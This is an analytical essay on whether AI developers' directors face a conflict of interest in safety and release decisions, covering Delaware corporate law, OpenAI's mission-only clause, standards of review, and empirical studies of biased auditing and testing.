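Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students, whose board had approved a deal that would raise two lenders' combined ownership from 25% to nearly 85%, according to Wachtell Lipton. The court held that these directors do not have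 to seek the best price for stockholders when they sell control (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs*, 2026). The board of an AI developer that is a public benefit corporation could therefore choose a more cautious buyer over a higher bidder, but the ruling does not require it to put safety first.

### OpenAI's mission-only clause

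OpenAI's stricter rule for safety decisions is the strongest argument for treating an ordinary commercial motive as a conflict. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business since the company began selling products. When OpenAI reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for not opposing the change.

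Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says the charter of OpenAI's for-profit company must require directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The rule also covers the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitment.

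Suppose an AI developer's directors learn that a two-week delay for more safety testing would cost the company $200 million. How they may weigh that cost depends on the company's legal form.

| Question | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI's for-profit company, on safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can directors weigh the $200 million? | Yes | Yes, against other interests | No |
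| Must they weigh harm to outsiders? | Only if it affects stockholders | Yes | Yes, as part of the mission |
| Is owning stock a conflict? | No | Not by itself | Open to argument |
| Who can enforce the duty? | Stockholders | Stockholders with enough shares | The attorneys general and the nonprofit, and possibly other stockholders |

The argument that the stock is a conflict builds on Laster's reasoning. OpenAI's clause relies on section 141(a), one of the ways he suggested to change directors' duties. If directors must serve only the mission on safety issues, stockholders' profits become an outside interest, much as the noteholders' claims were in *Revlon*. A director who owns stock then has a financial reason to breach that duty. Section 365(c) might not protect her, because it covers decisions that involve balancing, and the clause removes balancing from safety decisions.

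On the other side, a rule about what directors can consider does not settle who can decide. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which sets out what directors must do, from the standard of review, which a court uses to check whether they did it. OpenAI's clause changes the standard of conduct. A judge could still presume that directors had ignored the $200 million and make the challenger prove otherwise. The California Attorney General also required a majority of the directors to be independent, but did not bar directors from owning stock.

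Directors might also argue that making money serves the mission. They could say that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for safety research, and that a less careful rival might take the lead if it waits. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including both the safe development and the distribution of the technology, so directors could count delay as a loss to people who would have benefited. A judge would probably reject an argument broad enough to let directors consider any revenue, since the clause would then have no effect. Narrower arguments about funding or competition would be harder to dismiss, and directors could sincerely believe them while also wanting the money.

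The nonprofit benefits if the company grows. Besides its 26% stake, it has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards releasing models quickly. Read literally, the clause requires directors to ignore the nonprofit's financial interest as well, but directors who see that wealth as money for the mission may struggle to do so.

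The more convincing reading is that the clause makes commercial motives improper in safety decisions but does not make every director who owns stock conflicted. Minutes showing that directors took the $200 million into account would be evidence of a breach. Owning stock would make a breach more plausible, but would not by itself require directors to prove that the release was safe.

Enforcement depends largely on the two attorneys general. California's can take disputes over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and Delaware's represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But they would need evidence of those reasons. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet California's office every quarter, which may help officials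 find out about a problem but won't necessarily show them how directors reached a particular decision.

The nonprofit can also remove the for-profit company's directors, but when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's own directors sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be overseeing themselves. Other stockholders might try to enforce the charter, but the clause limits their profits. They can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote, which could discourage directors from holding back a lucrative model. The California agreement gives injured members of the public no right to sue.

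The agreement offers some protection against later changes to these rules. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or to a material reduction in its own rights as a stockholder. The notice requirement does not mention the mission-only clause, but removing that clause would conflict with paragraph 8, so the attorney general could object on that ground.

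### Pressure without a personal stake

Enhanced scrutiny fits commercial pressure more closely because it does not depend on self-dealing. In takeover cases, where directors may be protecting their jobs, Laster calls the problem a subtle conflict.

An AI developer's directors can face similar pressure. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors risked losing almost the entire workforce if they refused, though the employees did not offer them money.

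Enhanced scrutiny would also suit a decision about safeguards, because the developer's directors would have to explain why a filter that testers had bypassed in four days was good enough once it was repaired.

However, enhanced scrutiny protects stockholders in situations such as takeovers, where directors who want to keep their jobs may reject an offer that would benefit stockholders. When companies race to release a model, directors and stockholders usually want the same thing, and outsiders bear much of the risk. *Unocal* allowed directors to consider customers, employees and perhaps the wider community when responding to a bid. Laster interprets this as permission to protect those groups when harm to them would threaten the company and, ultimately, its stockholders.

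*Drakes Landing* has not resolved how the standard applies to public benefit corporations. Morrison Foerster (2026) suggests that courts might still use a modified form of enhanced scrutiny when these companies sell control. Even if they do, moving from reviewing the sale of a company to reviewing the release of a product would be a large further step. Legislators could adopt the test for AI safety decisions, but judges are unlikely to extend it that far on their own.

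### The duty to oversee critical safety risks

Directors can also breach their duty of loyalty by failing to oversee the company, even if they gain nothing by it. The modern rule comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Stockholders must show that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the problems it revealed.

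This test is demanding because stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Even serious carelessness is not enough. If stockholders prove bad faith, the company's charter cannot exempt the directors from damages.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. A listeria outbreak linked to its products had killed three people, and the company had recalled everything it sold. According to the stockholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and had no procedure for managers to report contamination. Managers had received repeated warnings that never appeared in the board's minutes. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government food safety rules, but the court found that this did not show any effort by the directors to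 monitor the company's most important risk, and it allowed the case to continue.

The Court of Chancery reached a similar decision about Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing had developed the plane quickly to compete with a new Airbus model. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge found that these allegations, if true, could show that the board had failed both to create a safety reporting system and to respond to a warning. The case then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

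An AI developer whose directors never asked about dangerous capabilities could face a similar claim. So could a board that heard about the filter's failure and refused to discuss it. But if directors received the report, questioned staff and wrongly decided that the repairs were enough, they would probably not be liable. Commercial pressure may lead people to interpret ambiguous evidence too favourably, and the oversight duty does little to correct that.

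The duty also primarily protects the company. Stockholders bring these claims on its behalf, and any damages normally go to the company, as they did at Boeing. McRitchie made an oversight claim too, arguing that Meta had no system for monitoring the damage it did to investors' wider portfolios. Laster rejected the claim because the directors had no duty to protect those portfolios. Unsafe ice cream and aircraft soon caused heavy losses for the companies that made them, but an AI developer might lose nothing if someone used its model to plan an attack and investigators never identified the model.

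Directors have less freedom when a safety decision would break the law. Laster quotes an earlier ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company that had lost 29 miners in an explosion. The ruling held that a fiduciary cannot loyally pursue profit by knowingly violating the law. Laster rejects the theory that a company can treat a legal penalty as just another business cost.

This principle could matter for AI because California requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. Suppose directors know that a release would violate the framework, but approve it because a $1 million penalty is cheaper than losing $200 million through delay. They would be acting disloyally even though they were trying to make money for stockholders. The principle applies only if they know they are breaking the rules, which is harder to show when a framework is loosely worded.

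### What critics mean by a built-in conflict

Some legal scholars use "conflict" more broadly, to describe a clash between a company's investors and its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that this clash is built into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both raise billions of dollars from investors, then let people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians".

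Critics usually argue that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. The Harvard Law Review note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points to Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have moved away from its original commitments. Microsoft had considerable power over the board because it was both an investor and a supplier, and so did OpenAI's staff, because they were hard to replace.

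Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they also worry that guardians may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. It then gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

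Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors endangered investors' money by dismissing Altman, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Anthropic has reduced this risk by letting a supermajority of stockholders remove its guardians, but this also makes it harder for the guardians to resist investors on safety.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and a dispute over selling ice cream in Israel has little in common with a technical judgment about a dangerous model. The OpenAI example also depends partly on why the directors acted. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently one reason, while the board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, Fried and Reiter identify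 a real problem with asking directors to ignore profit. Investors normally do much to hold directors to account, and if they lose that role, someone else has to take it on.

Fan and Nguyen would rely more on legislation. After studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they call the companies' unusual structures "conflict-laden" and propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would address the failure at Blue Bell, where nobody on the board was responsible for safety. But with that requirement alone, committee members at an ordinary corporation would still owe their duties to stockholders.

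One advantage of a legal requirement over voluntary arrangements like OpenAI's clause is that it would also apply to competitors. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take the profitable opportunities that a more cautious company declines. If so, a developer whose directors faithfully ignored the $200 million might delay its own model but do little to reduce the danger to the public.

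## Whether the reasons for deference hold when outsiders bear the harm

Legislators could require stricter review of AI safety decisions even if no court would treat launch revenue as a conflict of interest. Whether they should depends partly on why judges defer to directors. Most of the usual reasons concern risks taken with stockholders' money, and some of them fail when the people at risk have no connection to the company.

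In *The Importance of the Business Judgment Rule*, Sharfman (2017) lists three of the reasons for deference: directors should not have to pay for honest mistakes, companies' own charters give boards wide authority, and judges are not business experts. The Delaware Court of Chancery discussed others in *Citigroup* (2009), including the risk of hindsight bias and the value of risk-taking. Stockholders had sued the bank's directors over large losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. They pointed to warnings such as falling house prices, rising foreclosures and failing lenders. The court held that these warnings showed bad business decisions at most and rejected the claim that the directors had failed to oversee the bank's risks.

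### Expertise

The *Citigroup* opinion quotes an earlier warning about "second guessing by ill-equipped judges or juries". That concern applies at least as strongly to AI. A judge who struggles to assess a mortgage portfolio would probably find it harder to interpret a test of whether a model helps amateurs plan a biological weapon. The developer's staff also know the model better than anyone else does.

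Stein calls this kind of trust epistemic deference, which means believing a factual claim because of who makes it. He gives the example of a child who hopes for a snow day and trusts the weather forecast. The forecaster gains nothing if it snows, whereas an AI developer makes money if its experts conclude that a model is safe. The experts' knowledge is a good reason to take their evidence seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their conclusion unchecked.

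Technical expertise also covers only part of the decision. Engineers can estimate how often a filter fails, but neither they nor corporate directors have special authority on how much danger the public should accept to get a model a month earlier. As Miller (2023) stresses, directors of an ordinary corporation must put stockholders first, so a court that defers to them is trusting their judgment about what is good for stockholders, not about whether a product is safe enough for everyone else.

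### Hindsight

Judges have worried about hindsight for centuries. Sharfman quotes a 1742 ruling in which England's Lord Chancellor said it was unjust for a judge to say, after things had gone badly, that directors had foreseen it. The Delaware Court of Chancery similarly said in *Citigroup* that a huge loss can follow from a good decision if the company was unlucky.

Hindsight bias is fully a reason for deference when a court reviews an AI release after a disaster. If someone used the model for an attack, it would look like an obvious warning that testers had once bypassed its filter in four days, even if staff had good grounds for trusting the repair. But a reviewer who examines the decision before release doesn't know the outcome either, so hindsight bias is a reason to review early and to be careful about punishing people later.

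Outcomes can also make a bad decision look good. If each release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a careless developer could still build up a long and reassuring record.

### Fear of liability

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes summaries of US law, says in its draft chapter *Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* (2022) that the business judgment rule is meant to encourage rational risk-taking. It cites a Delaware ruling that "only a very small probability of director liability" could lead a board to avoid risky investments altogether.

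Suppose a director owns 1% of a company that is considering a project with an even chance of gaining $300 million or losing $100 million. The company's expected gain is $100 million, and her share is $1 million. If the project loses money and a court has a 10% chance of making her repay the loss, her expected liability is $5 million, so she would reject a project that stockholders should want.

An AI developer may have an incentive to take too much risk, since other people would bear most of the harm from an accident. In that case, some fear of liability would improve its decisions. Reviewers can also avoid the problem of personal liability by ordering a delay instead of damages.

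*Citigroup* shows how little weight outsiders carry in this part of the law. The court said that even "catastrophic losses", meaning losses to the company, are not evidence of misconduct (quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2009). According to Open Casebook's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, boards' risk-taking before 2008 helped bring the whole economy close to collapse. People who lost jobs or homes as a result were not parties to the case, and the court justified its deference by the returns that risk-taking earns for investors.

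### Choice and diversification

Stockholders elect directors, buy shares under a charter that gives the board its powers, and can usually sell if they dislike how it uses them. They can also spread their money across many companies. If a company has a 90% chance of gaining 20% and a 10% chance of losing everything, its expected return is 8%. Someone with all their savings in that company might find the risk too great, but an investor who owns 100 such companies, with independent outcomes, can expect a return fairly close to 8% and so wants directors to take the risk.

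These reasons for deference don't apply to someone who dies in an attack planned with an AI model. They did not choose the directors or agree to the charter, and they had no shares to sell. McRitchie's argument about Meta implies that diversified investors would also be harmed if an accident damaged the whole economy.

Users are in between, since they choose the product and benefit from it but may know little about its dangers. A developer could also argue that the public has agreed to the risks through its elected representatives, who have mostly left these decisions to companies. That is some evidence of consent, but legislators who require a company to publish and follow its own rules have not necessarily agreed to every risk it takes under those rules.

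### A worked example of delay

In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model now or spend another month testing it and improving its safeguards. Waiting would cost the developer $1 billion and take 0.1 percentage points off the chance of an accident that would cause $5 trillion of harm.

The delay avoids $5 billion of expected harm (0.001 × $5 trillion). But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, because it cannot pay out more than it is worth, and limited liability limits its stockholders' losses to what they invested. The delay therefore saves the developer an expected $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion). A developer that considered only money would release the model rather than spend $1 billion to save $50 million.

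Users also lose from waiting a month for the model. If they lose less than $4 billion, the total cost of waiting is below $5 billion, and the delay is better for society. If the delay reduces the chance of an accident by only 0.01 percentage points, it avoids $0.5 billion of expected harm. That is less than the developer's own cost, so release is better for both the developer and society.

The table assumes that users lose $1 billion by waiting, which makes the total cost of delay $2 billion.

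| Reduction in the chance of an accident | Expected harm avoided | Developer's expected saving | Developer prefers | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $0.5 billion | $5 million | Release | Release |
| 0.1 points | $5 billion | $50 million | Release | Delay |
| 3 points | $150 billion | $1.5 billion | Delay | Delay |

Society prefers delay once the reduction exceeds 0.04 points, but the developer prefers it only above 2 points. If the reduction falls between those figures, the developer gains by releasing a model that society would rather delay. Laster describes the same incentive in a factory whose owners keep all the profit from a cheaper, dirtier process but suffer only a little of the pollution.

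The answer depends on a probability that the developer's staff estimate, and careful analysts could disagree about it in good faith by a factor of ten. If the true reduction is 0.1 points and staff estimate 0.01, they will calculate that release is best for everyone. A reviewer who accepts their estimate will have little else to check and will not see the conflict of interest in the calculation.

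Deference about how much to investigate would make this worse. *Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* treats the amount of information directors gather as a business decision, partly because gathering more could cause delay or lose an opportunity. That makes sense for an ordinary investment, because the company bears the losses if it investigates too little. In the example, a developer that skipped the extra month of testing would save $1 billion, but outsiders would bear nearly all the added risk.

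These figures describe an incentive, and people do not always follow their incentives. Staff may care about victims for the victims' own sake, and staff and their families could be among those harmed.

### Liability and reputation

Developers already have reasons to avoid accidents, because victims can sue and customers can leave. Those reasons may be enough when the harm is moderate. If the accident in the example would cause $40 billion of damage and courts would make the developer pay for all of it, stricter review might add little.

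If the harm is $5 trillion, other people bear 99% of it even if every lawsuit succeeds. Loss of reputation does not increase the developer's share, because the $50 billion already includes the value of its future business. If attacks were so hard to trace that the developer lost nothing half the time, its expected saving from delay would fall from $50 million to $25 million.

Compulsory insurance could increase the amount available to victims, though insurers also have limits. Laster mentions taxes on harmful activities as another remedy. A tax equal to the expected harm would correct the developer's incentive, but to set it, officials would have to estimate the probability of an accident, which is the same problem a reviewer faces.

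### The costs of stricter review

Delaying a release can also harm outsiders. If 100 million users would each lose $50 by waiting a month, their total loss is $5 billion, and society should prefer release even if waiting would reduce the risk by 0.1 points. If doctors would use the model to find treatments, some patients might die because of the delay, and they had no more say in choosing the reviewers than accident victims had in choosing the developer. Laster notes that companies tend to do too little of an activity when others get some of its benefits for free, so a developer might undervalue an early release.

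A reviewer should therefore count these losses as well as the risk of an accident. The developer has a strong incentive to supply evidence about the losses, because its revenue depends partly on how much users value the model. Potential accident victims usually have nobody with a comparable budget to argue for them.

Outside reviewers may also be slower than the developer and no more accurate. How accurate they need to be depends on the cost of their mistakes. In the table, delaying the release with the 0.1-point reduction saves society $3 billion, while delaying the one with the 0.01-point reduction wastes $1.5 billion. On these figures, review is worthwhile if it causes fewer than two needless delays for each dangerous release it stops, ignoring the cost of the review itself. If waiting cost users $3 billion instead of $1 billion, reviewers would have to be right far more often, because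 a correct delay would save only $1 billion and a needless one would waste $3.5 billion.

Reviewers have interests too. An official might expect severe blame for an accident and almost none for a delay, and so hold back safe models. Another might hope for a job at a developer, or work for a government that wants its companies to lead the world in AI. Review by such people could replace one bias with another. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting deadlines and requiring reviewers to publish their reasons, including an estimate of what users would lose from a delay.

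### Full deference, a reversed burden or graduated review

Suppose a developer plans five releases. A month's delay would reduce the chance of an accident by 0.1 points for one of them and by 0.01 points for each of the other four. The other costs are the same as in the table. The best policy is to delay only the release with the 0.1-point reduction.

| Form of review | What happens | Expected loss compared with the best policy |
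|---|---|---|
| Full deference to a developer that considers only money | All five go ahead | $3 billion |
| Reversed burden that the developer can never meet | All five wait a month | $6 billion |
| Graduated review, fairly accurate | The dangerous release and one other wait | $1.5 billion |
| Graduated review, inaccurate | One of the safer releases waits, but the dangerous one goes ahead | $4.5 billion |

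Full deference takes little time or money, and it works well if most releases are safe or if staff resist the financial incentive. It works worst when a rare accident would cause far more harm than the developer could pay for.

Reversing the burden of proof would require developers to prove that a release is safe enough. This would give them a reason to produce better evidence, but proof may be impossible when the probability of disaster is very small. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 5,000 releases leads to disaster, a developer would need about 15,000 comparable releases without one. If no developer could meet the burden, the effect would be a compulsory delay. With these figures, that would be better than full deference only if more than a third of releases were of the dangerous kind.

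McRitchie's lawsuit against Meta's directors shows how hard such a burden could be to meet. He suggested applying his theory first to "systemically significant" companies, meaning those with an unusually large effect on the economy. Laster noted that courts would then have to decide whether directors with concentrated holdings had proved that their actions did not harm the economy as a whole. A question about one model's safeguards would be narrower, but meeting the burden could still require evidence that nobody has.

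Under graduated review, the reviewer would look harder as the developer's stake and the possible harm increased. If the developer could pay for a product's worst plausible accident, the reviewer might need to check only that staff were honest and informed. If the possible harm were much greater, the developer would have to show that its decision was reasonable, much as directors do under Delaware's intermediate standard. The reviewer would reserve full review, in which the developer must prove that release was safe enough, for the most extreme cases. This limit would address Sharfman's warning that without the business judgment rule, every challenged board decision could face a fairness review.

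The main difficulty is predictability. Stein quotes a Delaware judge who said of a change in that state's standards of review that "the struggle is real". Legislators could reduce the confusion by stating what becomes stricter at each level, such as a demand for independent evidence on how the developer chose its tests.

Graduated review is the most promising of these options because it puts the most effort where the developer's incentives are worst, but it needs reviewers who can tell dangerous releases from safe ones better than chance. It also needs a trigger that the developer does not control. If review became stricter only when the developer estimated a high probability of an accident, a low estimate would justify the release and reduce scrutiny of that estimate. It would be safer to base the trigger on the size of the worst plausible harm, the developer's ability to pay for it and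 the revenue at stake, since outsiders can check at least the last two from financial records.

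## Experiments and field studies on conflicted judgment

If a developer's staff underestimate a risk by a factor of ten, the estimate alone will not show whether they made an ordinary mistake or the launch date influenced them. Most attempts to distinguish ordinary mistakes from the effect of having a stake in the outcome come from accounting, medicine and pollution control.

### Bias without bad faith

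Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which a company proposed questionable accounting. The rules did not clearly settle any of the cases. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time on average, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

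This gap is modest, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about 4% of the time if the auditors' role made no difference. The cases also had no agreed answers, so the company's auditors may have been too lenient or the investor's too strict.

Some features of the experiment probably made bias less likely than it is in ordinary work. The auditors had no real client, did not have to justify their answers, and could see from the title of their consent form that the study was about auditor independence and bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

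The auditors might have known they were favouring a client. To find out whether people believe their own biased judgments, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first gave advice that both the buyer and the seller would see. Each agent then gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

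In these private reports, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had a reason to be accurate and their clients would never see the reports, so they probably believed their figures. They also underestimated their own bias. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

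One explanation is that people who have argued for a high price remember the arguments for it more easily when they later try to be neutral. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) had earlier proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often do not realise how far a conflict has compromised them.

These results are a problem for deferential review, which would have passed most of the agents because they had all the available information and apparently meant what they wrote. A developer's employee who has spent a month assuring colleagues that a filter works is in a similar position when asked for a neutral opinion of it. A tester who has never taken a side may be less affected, because every agent in the experiment had advised a client before trying to be impartial.

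### Money and loyalty

The valuation experiment suggests that canceling launch bonuses for the people who make a developer's safety decisions would not be enough to remove their bias. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for a further payment of up to $10. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even agents on the flat fee sided with their clients, although they gained nothing by doing so.

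This does not show that money has no effect. Only 56 people acted as agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The payments were also tiny compared with an AI executive's stock.

In a further experiment with 112 people, Moore and colleagues paid every agent the flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations ($16.5 million) than the buyers' agents ($11.3 million). Spending a few minutes getting to know the client did not significantly increase the bias. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but that difference could also be due to chance.

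Studies of credit ratings suggest that larger sums do matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. They disagreed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

In a study of a single agency, an internal monitoring team judged bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. This is encouraging for AI developers that separate their evaluators from their sales staff, since both teams had the same employer. But the analysts were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the monitoring team may have been more skilled or had better information.

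### Bias in the choice of test

A stake can also influence which tests people run. Lundh and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

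Careless methods do not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on a standard checklist, which covers things like how researchers assign patients to treatments and whether they leave out results. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a study from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often.

Cochrane infers an industry bias that the usual checklist misses. A company might, for example, run an impeccable trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. But companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, in which case some of the difference would reflect which products they chose to study. Cochrane rates the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. It had only four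 papers on harms, too few to show a difference in either direction.

AI developers have similar freedom when they test a model, because they choose the tasks, the tools the model can use and how long testers keep trying. An inspector could confirm that the company preparing for its Friday decision ran its test properly and still not learn that a laboratory trial of the plans would have produced more worrying results.

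### Deadlines

A rival's launch also puts staff under time pressure. The closest evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which began collecting large fees from drug companies in the 1990s and in return agreed to deadlines for its reviews. By 2008, the fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs, and the agency had promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months.

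Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe "black box" warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

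Those corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings can change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too.

Even if the figures are right, the deadline may not have caused the problems. Reviewers probably spend longer on doubtful drugs, so the drugs they approve at the last minute may have been riskier from the start. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a related objection to a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, allowed for other possible causes, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. They were not entirely disinterested either, since Nardinelli had been an FDA economist during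 the original dispute.

This evidence only weakly supports the claim that deadlines make safety decisions worse. It also bears only indirectly on commercial conflicts, because the agency's reviewers did not share in the profits from the drugs they approved. Someone reviewing an AI release would do better to ask what testing the developer dropped to meet its launch date than to assume that the date distorted its staff's judgment.

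### Disclosure as a remedy

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is meant to help people allow for an adviser's stake when they use the advice.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally did not discount conflicted advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosing the conflict could also make the advice worse, because advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned people, and the warning gave them a strategic reason to exaggerate more.

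Suppose an adviser who benefits from high estimates tells a client that something worth $100 is worth $120, and the client believes her. If she has to disclose her interest, she might say $140 instead, expecting the client to reduce the figure. If he takes off only $10, he will believe it is worth $130, which is further from the truth than $120.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, later studied both of the advisers' reasons for exaggerating. Other laboratory experiments have been more favourable to disclosure, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and social norms can limit the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is partly defending his own earlier findings, but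 the reply is plausible because the agents in the valuation experiment did not know how biased they were, so they could not have told their clients how much to discount their advice.

Reputation may not correct for conflicts of interest. In an experiment in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers told clients about the value of different jars of coins. The advisers had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable, but also had their reputations to consider. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI developers also compete for customers, but a customer who is happy with a model may never find out that it endangered someone else.

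The public already knows that AI developers make money from releases, so disclosing it would tell them very little. Publishing the test results is more useful, because outside experts can then examine the evidence instead of guessing how far to discount the developer's conclusion. The experiments on disclosing a financial stake are not an argument against publishing these results.

### Changing who hires and pays the checker

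Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, and the necessary measurements alone would usually have cost more. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

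The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. About half continued under the old system, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
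4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system to check its accuracy. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19% in that range.

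The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all the pollutants studied. This was probably not because it attracted more honest auditors, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system still reported 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

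Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings under the old system, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

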